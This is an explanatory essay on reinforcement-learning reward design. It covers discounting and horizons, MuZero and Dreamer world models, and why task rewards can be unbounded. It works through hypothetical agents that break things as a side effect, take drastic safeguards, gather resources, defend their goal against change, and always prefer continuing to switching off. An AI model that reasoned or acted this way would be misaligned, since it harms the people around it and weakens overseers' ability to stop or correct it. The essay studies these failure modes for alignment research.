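# Task rewards, learned world models and long-horizon planning: side effects and the limits of short horizons

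## Rewards, episodes and learned world models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to increase the total. Often a few lines of code compute the reward by scoring one thing, such as a game won, a block collected or a parcel delivered. Some agents also learn to predict the results of their actions and use the predictions to find better behaviour. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented one such agent, MuZero, which plays board games and Atari video games. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran the third version of another, Dreamer, on more than 150 tasks, from video games to simulated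 robots.

If an agent is rewarded only for finishing its task and can predict the consequences of its actions, what happens to everything the task does not mention? Does it help to give the agent a deadline, or to make distant rewards count for less than near ones? Results from MuZero and Dreamer are not enough to answer these questions, because both systems work in games and simulators where little can go wrong. Answers about more capable agents also rely on theory and projection.

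### A warehouse robot

For example, a robot might carry parcels from warehouse shelves to a loading dock. The *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including where the robot is, how full its battery is, where the parcels are, who is walking past, and the crates of glassware stacked in the middle of an aisle. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as roll forward, turn, lift, set down or wait. The robot takes one action every second. The *policy* is the rule that chooses an action for each state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes that network. The *reward* is +1 when the scanner at the dock registers a parcel, and 0 at every other second.

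The robot has cameras but no direct access to the state of the world. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, separates this hidden state from the agent's internal state, which the agent updates with each new observation. For example, a worker standing behind a shelf is part of the world's state but may be missing from the robot's internal state.

The +1 per parcel is a *task reward*, which is computed by code and scores success at one job and nothing else. There is no penalty for toppling a crate, blocking a fire door or making a worker jump aside. The programmer need not have been callous or careless to choose this reward, since the scanner already on the wall counts parcels.

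Rewards in published research are similar. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft by giving it +1 for each of twelve items on the way to the diamond (a log, a plank, a stick and so on), once per run. It also received −0.01 for each heart of its own health it lost and +0.01 for each heart it regained. In chess, Go and shogi, MuZero received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, at the last move.

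A small change to the reward code can make a large difference. Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, points out that if one swaps the signs for winning and losing, the same algorithm that would have become superhuman at the board game Reversi becomes superhuman at losing it. Murphy gives the best-known extreme case, which he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An agent rewarded for the number of paper clips it makes might turn the entire planet over to producing them, since nobody had thought to rule that out. This is a thought experiment, and it assumes an agent capable of doing so.

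### Episodes, returns and the effective horizon

An *episode* is one run of the task, after which the environment returns to a starting state and rewards stop counting. In Dreamer's Minecraft experiments, an episode lasted until the player died or 36,000 steps had passed (30 minutes at 20 steps a second), and the next began in a newly generated world. Other tasks have no natural end; Murphy calls these continual. For the warehouse robot, let an episode be one eight-hour shift, or 28,800 steps. At the end, the parcel count resets to zero, the robot returns to its charger and the staff restock the shelves. A simulator resets everything between episodes, but in a warehouse, glass that breaks on Monday is still broken on Tuesday, after Monday's score is final.

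An agent that cared only about the next second's reward would never set off for a distant shelf. Training therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones scaled down:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$. Rewards after the end of an episode are zero.

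Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task might go on forever, provided the individual rewards are bounded, and it favours policies that reach the goal sooner. Suppose the robot is holding a parcel and can drive round the stack of glassware in 60 seconds or push straight through it in 40. With $\gamma = 0.997$ per second, the delivery is worth $0.997^{60} \approx 0.835$ by the long route and $0.997^{40} \approx 0.887$ by the short one. Pushing through scores about six per cent higher because the calculation includes the delivery time but not the damage to the glassware.

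How far ahead does a discounted sum reach? Take a reward of 1 at every step, without end. The return is then a geometric series:

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.997$, $1/(1-\gamma) = 1/0.003 \approx 333$. An endless stream of equal rewards then has the same return as 333 steps of undiscounted reward, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the *effective horizon*. Hafner and colleagues list 333 as Dreamer's "discount horizon" and used it for every task. Schrittwieser and colleagues used the same $\gamma$ for MuZero on Atari.

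Rewards beyond step 333 still count, however. A reward 333 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and one 1,000 steps away keeps 5%. The weight doesn't fall to 0.1% until around 2,300 steps. In the endless stream above, the rewards beyond the effective horizon still contribute more than a third of the total.

The duration of a step also varies between tasks. At Minecraft's 20 steps a second, 333 steps last less than 17 seconds, whereas experienced human players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond. At the start of the game, a diamond 20 minutes away has a weight of less than one part in $10^{30}$. The rewards for the eleven earlier items presumably do much to bridge that gap, since each is a nearer target than the diamond. The warehouse robot takes one step a second, so its effective horizon is about five and a half minutes. If it delivers a parcel every minute, it will have moved 480 by the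 end of the shift, but its return at the start of the shift is only about 5. Increasing the robot's rate to ten decisions a second without changing $\gamma$ would cut its horizon to 33 seconds.

Murphy also interprets the discount factor as a constant chance of $1-\gamma$ that the interaction ends at the next step. On this interpretation, an agent with $\gamma = 0.997$ has a 0.3% chance of termination at every step and can expect to last about 333 steps. Discounting then works like a deadline at an unknown time, unlike the end of the shift, which is known in advance. Designers set the two separately, and they can differ. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls the agent "myopic". With $\gamma = 1$, there is no discounting, but the total reward is still finite if the episode is sure to end. MuZero used $\gamma = 1$ in board games, so a win counted the same however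 many moves away it was.

### Estimating what has not happened yet

A return lies in the future, so an agent has to estimate it. A *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a given policy. In Dreamer, a separate network called the critic estimates this value. For the warehouse robot, the value should be high when the robot is loaded and close to the dock, and low when it is in the far aisle with no load and a flat battery. Plugging in at the charger earns no reward but can lead to a higher-value state, because a charged robot can then deliver more parcels.

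The robot does not have to wait until the end of a shift to learn such values. The return has a convenient property: it equals the reward now plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step onward. A value function can therefore learn from its own later estimates. The simplest rule of this kind, temporal-difference learning, is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

where $s$ is the current state, $s'$ the one that follows, $r$ the reward in between and $\eta$ a small step size. Say the robot's estimate for its present position is 0.5. It rolls forward, receives no reward, and finds itself in a position it values at 0.9. The bracket compares the old estimate of 0.5 with $0 + 0.997 \times 0.9 \approx 0.897$, and the estimate moves up a little.

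*Bootstrapping* means using $V(s')$ in place of rewards that have not yet been observed or simulated. Each update looks one step ahead, but over many updates the credit for a delivery spreads back to positions minutes before it. The length of an agent's simulations can therefore understate its foresight. Dreamer simulates only about 15 steps at a time during training, and its critic estimates the rewards beyond them.

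### With a world model and without one

The robot could learn its job from reward alone. In *model-free* learning, an agent tries actions, sees what reward follows and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the return that follows each possible action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. A robot trained this way doesn't predict whether crates will fall, but it may still learn to push through them if doing so has led to quicker deliveries. It can therefore cause damage without foreseeing it. Murphy notes that model-free methods may need a great many interactions to find a good policy, which is a serious drawback when every interaction involves a real robot.

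*Planning* means working out what candidate actions would lead to before taking one. To plan, an agent needs a model of its environment, which people can sometimes provide. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor at the AI company DeepMind, had a perfect simulator of chess, shogi or Go. As AlphaZero searched through possible continuations, the simulator supplied the legal moves, the position each move produced and whether the game was over. A busy warehouse has no such simulator, and Schrittwieser and colleagues give this lack as the reason planners like AlphaZero do not carry over directly to robotics, industrial control or intelligent assistants.

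The remaining option is to learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what follows from an action: the next internal state, the reward and sometimes whether the episode ends. Dreamer's world model predicts all three. MuZero learned its model without being given the rules of the games it played, and it matched AlphaZero, which was given the rules, in Go, chess and shogi. In practice, as Murphy describes, learning and planning alternate. A half-trained policy gathers experience, which improves the model, and the better model improves the policy.

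With a good world model, the warehouse robot can find the short route without first breaking a crate. It can predict that the stack will give way and that the parcel will reach the dock after 40 seconds. If it pushes through because of that prediction, it is doing *consequentialist planning*, which means choosing actions for their expected outcomes. Its prediction may well include the broken glass, but the glass does not change the comparison, which is still 0.887 against 0.835.

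### Why brain-like AI might run on task rewards

People may also think by planning with a learned model. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that the human brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented. In his account, the reward function is a set of innate drives, located mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He finds that researchers working between neuroscience and AI study learning and planning far more than these drives, so engineers could copy how the brain learns and plans before anyone understands compassion and the other social drives. Byrnes notes that a MuZero whose reward is always zero only ever produces random outputs, so the engineers would still have to supply some reward, and they already know how to write one that counts finished tasks.

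This is a forecast about a technology that does not exist, and it relies on a disputed picture of the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises Byrnes's division of the brain into a "learning subsystem" and a "steering subsystem" as a remarkable synthesis. But Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject its central premise, that the cortex starts with no useful content and learns everything from scratch. His point about convenience depends less on the neuroscience. Anyone who has a working planner but no tested way to encode concern for other people will find a task reward the easiest thing to give it, whether or not the planner resembles a brain. Byrnes also predicts that the resulting system would be callously indifferent to human welfare, which needs a separate argument.

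## How MuZero and Dreamer turn a task reward into behaviour

Whether a planner with a task reward would be callous depends partly on how the reward shapes its behaviour. MuZero and Dreamer both learn a world model from experience. MuZero uses its model to search through imagined futures before each decision, whereas Dreamer imagines futures during training and then uses a policy network to choose each action without searching.

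### MuZero's three functions

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks trained together. The *representation function* $h$ turns recent observations into a hidden state, an array of numbers that represents the current situation. In Atari games, the observations are the last 32 screen images and the actions that led to them. The *dynamics function* $g$ takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and predicts the resulting reward and next hidden state. The *prediction function* $f$ takes a hidden state and outputs its value and a policy, which gives a probability for each possible action.

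$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The superscripts count imagined steps. For the warehouse robot, $h$ would run once on the latest camera images, and $g$ could then run repeatedly, without generating images, to imagine rolling forward twice and then turning left. The hidden state only has to support good predictions of reward, value and policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues do not require it to match the true state of the world, or even to hold enough information to redraw the screen.

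### Searching before a decision

MuZero uses these functions in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined action sequences from the present hidden state. One pass through the tree is a *simulation*. It starts at the root and follows the most promising branches until it reaches an action that the search has not yet tried there. MuZero applies the dynamics function once, to get the reward and the next hidden state, and the prediction function once, to get that state's value and likely next actions. It then carries the result back up the path and updates the average score of every action along it. For a path of $l$ imagined actions, the score at the root is

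$$G = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r^l + \gamma^l v^l$$

The last term is the bootstrap. It stands for everything that would happen after the search stops looking.

Which branches count as promising? At each state in the tree, MuZero takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the action's average score so far, $P$ is the probability the policy network gave it, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N(s)$ is the total for all actions in that state. The factor $c$ stays close to 1.25 in searches of the size used here. Early on, the second term dominates, and the search mostly follows the policy network's probabilities. As visits accumulate, that term shrinks and the search depends mostly on the average scores. MuZero runs 800 simulations for each move in board games and 50 for each decision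 in Atari, then picks an action according to how often the search visited it.

The robot from the previous section can deliver its parcel in 40 seconds by pushing through the glassware or in 60 by going round. If the search simulates only the first three seconds of each route, it encounters no reward. But an accurate value function gives the position reached after those three seconds a value of $0.997^{37} \approx 0.895$ on the short route and $0.997^{57} \approx 0.843$ on the long one. Discounting each by three more steps gives 0.887 and 0.835, the same figures as for the complete deliveries, so the search can choose the destructive route without simulating the robot's arrival at the dock.

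Atari scores vary widely from game to game, so MuZero also rescales the average scores before comparing actions, setting the lowest in the tree to 0 and the highest to 1. If 0.835 and 0.887 were the lowest and highest, they would become 0 and 1, and a six per cent advantage would count as much as the difference between a loss and a win.

### What MuZero learns from

MuZero stores the games it plays, along with the results of its searches. For each training example, it takes a stretch of this play, runs the representation function on the first moment, and applies the dynamics function five times using the actions it took. At each of these points, it compares its predictions with three targets.

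The reward prediction is trained to match the reward received. The policy network is trained to match the share of visits that the search gave to each action at that step. Because the search usually improves on the network's initial policy, learning to predict its results gives the next search a better starting point.

The value target in Atari combines ten real rewards with an estimate of the rest:

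$$z_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}, \qquad n = 10$$

The last term, $\nu_{t+n}$, is the value that the search computed ten steps later. In board games, MuZero does not bootstrap and instead uses the final result as the value target for every position. It also omits the reward target, because there are no rewards before the game ends.

Training adjusts all three networks to make the sum of the errors small:

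$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \left( \text{reward error}_k + \text{value error}_k + \text{policy error}_k \right)$$

plus a small penalty on large network weights. All the errors concern the score or the choice of actions. MuZero gets no credit for predicting anything else.

To test how much the search adds, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced this training objective with Q-learning and switched off the search, keeping the network size and the amount of training the same. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the Q-learning version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. They suspect that the search gives the networks a stronger signal to learn from. Surprisingly, six simulations per move were enough for effective learning, although Ms. Pac-Man has eight possible actions, so the search could not try them all.

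### A world model can leave out the glass

The previous section described a planning robot that might predict the broken glass and ignore it. A model like MuZero's might not predict the glass at all.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, worked out which models are good enough for planning. They call a model proper value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies, if every policy in the set has the same value in the model as in reality:

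$$\tilde{v}_\pi(s) = v_\pi(s) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ in the set and every state } s$$

A value-equivalent model can be wrong about a great deal. In a small four-room grid world, Grimm and colleagues sampled one in which the agent moved diagonally, which the real grid did not allow. The errors balanced out, so every policy kept its correct value.

Two of their theorems bear on side effects. The first says that if a state splits into two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the value of every policy in the set depends only on $x$, then a value-equivalent model may give $y$ any dynamics. For the robot, let $y$ be the condition of the glassware, and assume that broken glass never slows a delivery. The model could predict that the glasses survive, shatter or vanish, and its values would still be correct. The second theorem says that if a model is value equivalent for all policies, the best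 policy in the model is also the best policy in the real environment. Judging such a model by the robot's score would therefore not reveal errors in its predictions about the glass.

Both theorems are about ideal models. Grimm and colleagues connect them to MuZero by showing, with some simplifications and a smoothness assumption, that reducing MuZero's loss also reduces the error in value equivalence. But this result covers only the policy that MuZero is currently following, while the optimality theorem requires value equivalence for at least all deterministic policies, so its guarantee does not extend to MuZero. The theory also shows only that a model may leave out irrelevant details. Whether MuZero's networks do so depends on what is easy for them to learn. A crate that blocks the robot's way is relevant to its score, but the crate's contents may not be.

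### Dreamer practises inside its model

DreamerV3's world model also uses a compressed state, but it is trained to reconstruct what the agent saw. An encoder compresses each observation into a set of discrete codes, and a recurrent network combines these with past actions in a memory that it carries from step to step. Other networks use the codes and the memory to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the observation itself. Another network predicts the next codes from the memory alone, so the model can keep predicting without new observations. Given five frames of a 3D maze and the actions that followed, it generated the next 45 frames.

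A robot with this kind of model would have to learn something about the glass, because shards on the floor change the camera image. Hafner and colleagues tested how much Dreamer relies on such reconstruction by stopping either the reconstruction errors or the reward and value errors from shaping the model's internal state on 14 tasks. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstruction. So Dreamer may represent far more of the world than its reward depends on, but representing the extra detail doesn't by itself give it any weight when Dreamer chooses actions.

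The actor, Dreamer's policy network, learns entirely from imagined experience. Each imagined rollout starts from a moment in stored play. The actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the reward, the next state and whether the episode continues, and the actor chooses again. Hafner and colleagues give the rollout length as 16 steps in their text and 15 in their list of settings. The two figures would be consistent if a rollout has 16 states joined by 15 actions.

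For each imagined state, Dreamer computes a *λ-return*, which mixes predicted rewards with the critic's estimates. With $v_{t+1}$ for the critic's estimate at the state that follows (the paper indexes this term slightly differently), it is

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\left[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\right], \qquad R^\lambda_T = v_T$$

The continuation prediction $c_t$ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, so a predicted ending removes all later rewards from the sum. The number $\lambda$ controls how soon the critic's estimate replaces the predicted rewards. With $\lambda = 0$, the calculation would use one predicted reward and the critic's estimate of the rest, while with $\lambda = 1$ it would use every predicted reward in the rollout and the critic's estimate only at the last state. Dreamer uses $\lambda = 0.95$.

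The critic learns to predict these λ-returns. The actor learns from the difference between the λ-return and the critic's estimate, so an action becomes more likely if its return was above the estimate and less likely if it was below. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor trying new actions. Meanwhile, the agent keeps playing the real game, which supplies fresh experience for the world model.

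### Planning in training and at decision time

Murphy classes MuZero's search as decision-time planning. Background planning is his term for using a model to improve the policy in advance, and DreamerV3 fits that description. When DreamerV3 acts, it encodes the latest observation, updates its memory and samples an action from the actor, "without lookahead planning" as Hafner and colleagues put it.

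Predicted consequences still explain what a Dreamer-like robot does. Suppose that, in its imagined rollouts, pushing through the crates of glassware brought parcels to the dock sooner. Training would make the actor more likely to push, and from then on the robot would push without predicting anything. A MuZero-like robot would compare the predicted results of pushing and not pushing each time it met the crates. Both robots would break the glass, and an inspector who found no search running in the Dreamer-like robot could not conclude that its behaviour had nothing to do with planning.

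After training, MuZero can play Atari well even when its policy network alone chooses the actions, as Schrittwieser and colleagues found when they cut its search to a single simulation. They take this as a sign that the network had absorbed the benefits of search. More search improved the scores slightly, up to about 100 simulations, and then stopped helping. In Go, longer searches helped much more. A network trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move played better as its search time increased to ten seconds, and it matched AlphaZero, which uses a perfect simulator, over the whole range.

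Search at decision time should matter most when something has changed. If the staff moved the loading dock overnight, a MuZero-like robot might find a new route by searching, provided its model and value function still made sensible predictions. A Dreamer-like robot would need more training unless its actor already generalised to the new layout.

### Dreamer 4 learns from recordings

MuZero and DreamerV3 both learn by acting in the environment, and a half-trained robot that did this in a real warehouse could do a lot of damage. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid human players, including their mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 did not act in the game until the final tests.

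Dreamer 4 was trained in three phases. First, the world model learned to predict the video, given the players' actions. The second phase added two small networks to the model, a policy head and a reward head. The policy head learned to imitate the players (behaviour cloning). The reward head used event labels that came with the recordings to learn to predict when a player had completed one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe. In the third phase, the policy practised inside the world model, and the reward head scored the imagined events with no real game to correct its errors.

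The third phase again used $\gamma = 0.997$, λ-returns and a learned value function. But the policy's training objective differed from DreamerV3's in two ways. It used only the sign of the difference between the λ-return and the value estimate and ignored its size, so an action that did slightly better than expected got the same encouragement as one that did far better. Hafner and colleagues chose this so that all 20 tasks would receive equal attention, whatever the scale of their returns. They also added a penalty for departing from the cloned policy:

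$$0.3 \times \text{KL}\left[\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{cloned}}(\cdot \mid s)\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In this direction, it is large when the new policy favours actions that the cloned policy would almost never take. It is meant to keep the agent's behaviour reasonable while it looks for improvements.

Hafner and colleagues then ran Dreamer 4 in the real game for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each. Obtaining a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 did it in 0.7% of episodes. Before the third phase, the same policy never got a diamond. Practice in imagination also raised the share of episodes with an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, from 17% to 29%. DreamerV3 had obtained diamonds in 0.4% of episodes at the end of its training, but the two figures are hard to compare because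 DreamerV3 learned in the game itself, had shorter episodes and could craft items with a single command.

### Sixteen imagined steps and a task of twenty thousand

Sixteen steps of Minecraft last less than a second. How can an agent that imagines so little of the future complete a task that lasts 20 minutes? Part of the answer is the critic. For an endless stream of equal rewards, the share of the return that lies beyond the first 16 steps is

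$$\gamma^{16} = 0.997^{16} \approx 0.953$$

About 95% of the return therefore comes from outside the rollout. The λ-return relies on the critic even more, since it mixes in the critic's estimates before the rollout ends. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the imagined rewards directly supply only about 3% of the total if the critic is accurate. MuZero's value target in Atari is similar, with $0.997^{10}$, or 97%, of the return coming after its ten real rewards. These shares depend on when the rewards come. If the robot is five seconds from the dock, the rollout includes the delivery. But if its battery is flat and it ought to charge before going anywhere, nearly all the benefit comes after the rollout, so the critic has to estimate it.

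However, the critic can't propagate a reward over 20,000 steps. At that distance, discounting gives a diamond a weight of $0.997^{20{,}000} \approx 10^{-26}$. An ideal planner with exact arithmetic and no other reward would still head for the diamond, but a neural network that estimates values from noisy data can't detect a weight this small. In DreamerV3's version of the task, losing one heart of health also brings an immediate penalty of 0.01, which is about $10^{24}$ times the present weight of a diamond 20,000 steps away.

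The milestone rewards described in the previous section bridged most of the distance for DreamerV3. The agent also receives the maximum quantity of each item it has held so far in the episode, so the critic's value estimates can reflect which milestones remain.

Hafner and colleagues gave Dreamer 4 more help. In the final tests, it followed their fixed list of 25 prompts, each with a count: mine ten logs, craft twenty planks, craft a crafting table, place it, and so on up to using an iron pickaxe. The last prompt, to mine diamonds, had an infinite count, so no other prompt replaced it. The list gave the order of the steps, so the agent did not have to discover that diamonds require iron or that iron requires stone.

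Dreamer 4's average time to reach each item shows how far apart the targets still were. At 20 actions a second, these times give the following distances and weights.

| Stretch of the task | Minutes | Actions | Weight of the reward at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to first log | 0.9 | 1,080 | 0.04 |
| Wooden pickaxe to cobblestone | 0.6 | 720 | 0.12 |
| Stone pickaxe to iron ore | 3.2 | 3,840 | 0.00001 |
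| Iron pickaxe to diamond | 7.4 | 8,880 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Start to diamond | 20.7 | 24,840 | 4 × 10⁻³³ |

The figures are rough because each average covers only the episodes that reached the item, and only about seven of the 1,000 reached a diamond. Still, prompts and milestones cannot be the whole explanation, because the final stretch is more than 25 times as long as the effective horizon of 333 steps. At the start of that stretch, the discounted reward for a diamond at its end is almost zero.

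Human play probably fills this gap. People who had just made an iron pickaxe went underground and dug for diamonds, and the cloned policy copied their digging without needing a return that extended that far ahead. The imagined rollouts also started from moments in the recordings, half of them from stretches in which a player completed one of the tasks, so some must have begun close enough to a diamond for the reward to fall within the rollout. Practice also made Dreamer 4 faster at the earlier stages. It got its iron pickaxe after 13 minutes on average, compared with 17 for the cloned policy, so it had more of the hour left for digging.

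Without such bridges, these agents can fail completely at long tasks. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long sequence of precise moves before scoring any points. MuZero scored 0, while human testers averaged about 4,750. MuZero probably failed mainly because it never came across a reward to bootstrap from, not because of discounting.

Dreamer 4's success at collecting diamonds is therefore weak evidence that agents of this kind plan 20,000 steps ahead. Its learned values covered rewards only a few hundred or perhaps a thousand steps ahead, and the longer sequence of behaviour came from a list of prompts and the habits of human players. MuZero's board games are different because they used no discounting.

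### Where the reward enters

The reward enters each of the three agents at several points.

| | MuZero | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | Game score or final result | Code that scores the task | Event labels in recordings of human play |
| World model | Learns to predict reward, value and policy | Learns to predict reward, continuation and observations | Learns to predict video, then reward |
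| Value estimate | Real rewards plus a search value, or the final result | Imagined rewards plus the critic's own estimates | Imagined rewards plus the value head's own estimates |
| Policy | Copies the search | Favours actions with better than expected returns | The same, but stays close to the cloned policy |
| Moment of acting | Search compares predicted rewards and values | Actor alone | Policy head, given a task prompt |

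None of the three systems has a part that represents what its designers wanted the score to achieve. A warehouse manager who pays for a robot presumably wants undamaged goods to reach customers without anyone getting hurt. But the training process would receive only the +1 from the scanner, and the reward predictor, the critic and the policy would each learn from that number or from one another. Even Dreamer 4's prompts have no built-in meaning. The prompt for mining diamonds is the fifth entry in a list of 20, and the network learns to associate it with the fifth set of event labels.

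The penalty for leaving the cloned policy comes closest to an exception, because human habits can include restraint that nobody wrote into a reward. If the warehouse had recordings of forklift drivers who always steered round the glassware, a robot trained like Dreamer 4 would be penalised for pushing through it. This protection would depend on the drivers' habits and on how the penalty compared with the gain from faster deliveries. The penalty also depends only on how unusual an action is, so it would be just as large for a harmless shortcut that no driver had ever taken.

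## What makes a task goal unbounded

A warehouse robot that earns +1 per parcel never has a reason to stop, because the five-hundredth parcel counts as much as the first. In chess, the reward is capped at +1 for a win. A capped reward can still push a planner to extremes, because a goal can lack a stopping point in several ways and a maximum score removes only some of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote much of the AI material on Arbital, an online reference work. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a "task" as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. According to Arbital's *Mild optimization*, effort has no limit if, whatever the agent expects to achieve, it would prefer some other prospect that takes one more erg (a tiny amount) of energy.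 Such an agent would use all the energy it could get.

### Time, quantity, certainty and reach

A goal is unbounded in time if success has to last, for example when a dock must stay clear tomorrow as well as today. It is unbounded in quantity if every additional unit counts, and unbounded in reach if units count wherever they are. For example, a robot rewarded for parcels at any dock in the world could earn more reward by helping at docks it has never seen.

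Whether an agent keeps seeking more certainty depends on how it chooses its actions, not only on what the reward counts. An agent that maximises its expected reward prefers a 99.99% chance of success to a 99% chance. If it can never be completely sure of success, there may always be another precaution worth taking.

Small changes to the warehouse reward open or close these four possibilities for a robot that maximises expected reward:

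| Reward | Time | Quantity | Certainty | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per parcel at this dock until the shift ends | bounded | unbounded | unbounded | bounded |
| +1 per parcel at this dock, with no end | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded | bounded |
| +1 per second that this dock stays clear, with no end | unbounded | bounded | unbounded | bounded |
| +1 per parcel at any dock anywhere until the shift ends | bounded | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |
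| 1 if at least 100 parcels reach this dock by the end of the shift, otherwise 0 | bounded | bounded | unbounded | bounded |

The robot can move only a limited number of parcels in eight hours, but the reward in the top row has no cap. Bounded reach also doesn't keep the robot's activity near the dock, since work elsewhere may help with parcels there. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a superintelligence that wants only to paint one particular car red. It could still spend extra energy making sure the car was red, then build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

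### The broom and the cauldron

The last row of the table looks the safest, and it closely resembles a thought experiment from a talk at Google by Soares (2017), *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. MIRI, which Soares then led, published the transcript. In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Soares imagines that Mickey has given the broom a utility function, which is a score for each possible outcome:

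$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \end{cases}$$

The broom chooses an action with a high *expected utility*, meaning the average score weighted by probability, though not necessarily the highest. Overfilling earns no extra points. But because the score is either 0 or 1, the expected utility is the probability that the cauldron is full, and the broom can nearly always raise that probability a little. More water would help if the cauldron had a leak, for example, or if "full" meant slightly above the brim. Soares argues that if the broom is 99.9% sure of success and has resources to spare, it will look for ways to use them.

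Suppose that plain filling succeeds with probability 0.99, and drastic safeguarding (spare water tanks, guards at the door) raises this to 0.9999. Let $c$ be the cost of the safeguards, in the same units as the score. The broom chooses the safeguards whenever

$$0.9999 - c > 0.99, \quad \text{that is, whenever } c < 0.0099.$$

Mickey's function includes no costs, so $c = 0$ and the broom builds the tanks. It would also take a step from 0.9999 to 0.999999, even though that gains only 0.000099.

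A small penalty for effort would change this. With a penalty of 0.001 per step, the broom would take the first step but not the second. Discounting can also act as a penalty: at $\gamma = 0.997$ per second, the same improvement in a delivery's chance of success would justify a delay of three seconds but not four. However, such penalties cover only what the designer includes, so a penalty on the broom's labour would not account for the flooded floor.

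A deadline may not limit the effort an agent puts into a task. In Arbital's version, the cauldron has to be 90% full by 1 p.m., which bounds the goal in time, space and quantity. The broom still cannot be certain that it has succeeded, because its camera or memory may be faulty, and adding another bucket makes success slightly more probable. Arbital bases this on Cromwell's rule, which says never to assign a probability of exactly 1 to a claim about the world. There can then be an endless series of plans, each slightly better and more laborious than the one before.

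MuZero already chooses chess moves that make winning more certain, because its expected final reward rises with its chance of winning. This does no harm because MuZero can only make legal moves, and the game ends when somebody wins. Likewise, a robot that has received its reward for 100 parcels gains nothing by checking the count again, unless a later failure could take the reward away. The broom differs because its utility depends on the cauldron itself, which it can only observe imperfectly.

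The thought experiment therefore assumes a planner that cares about the state of the world, has many possible actions and can foresee their effects. It isn't evidence that anyone has built one. In the online discussion *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* (2026), a participant, Young, objects that the idea of maximising to reduce uncertainty "isn't empirically grounded, so far". Young notes that developers train current models to be helpful, a goal with no obvious end, and the models "stop just fine". This is a fair point about what training produces, but it doesn't change the calculation for an actual maximiser. The original question gives a more ordinary route to an open-ended goal, which is to reward an agent cumulatively, with no final reward and no penalty for time.

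### A bounded total can still leave more to gain

It's easy to confuse a goal that has a stopping point with a reward whose total is finite. Take the robot that earns 1 for every second the dock stays clear. With $\gamma = 0.997$, its discounted total after $T$ steps is

$$\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1-0.997^T}{0.003}$$

This can never exceed about 333, but it never stops rising either.

| Steps completed | Total so far | Added by the next step |
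|---|---|---|
| 333 | 211 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 317 | 0.05 |
| 2,300 | 333.0 | 0.001 |

The last column also understates what the robot gains by continuing. Discounting starts from the present, so when the robot reaches step 2,300, the next second is again worth 1 and the endless future 333, while switching off is worth 0. The robot therefore always has as much reason to continue as it had at the start.

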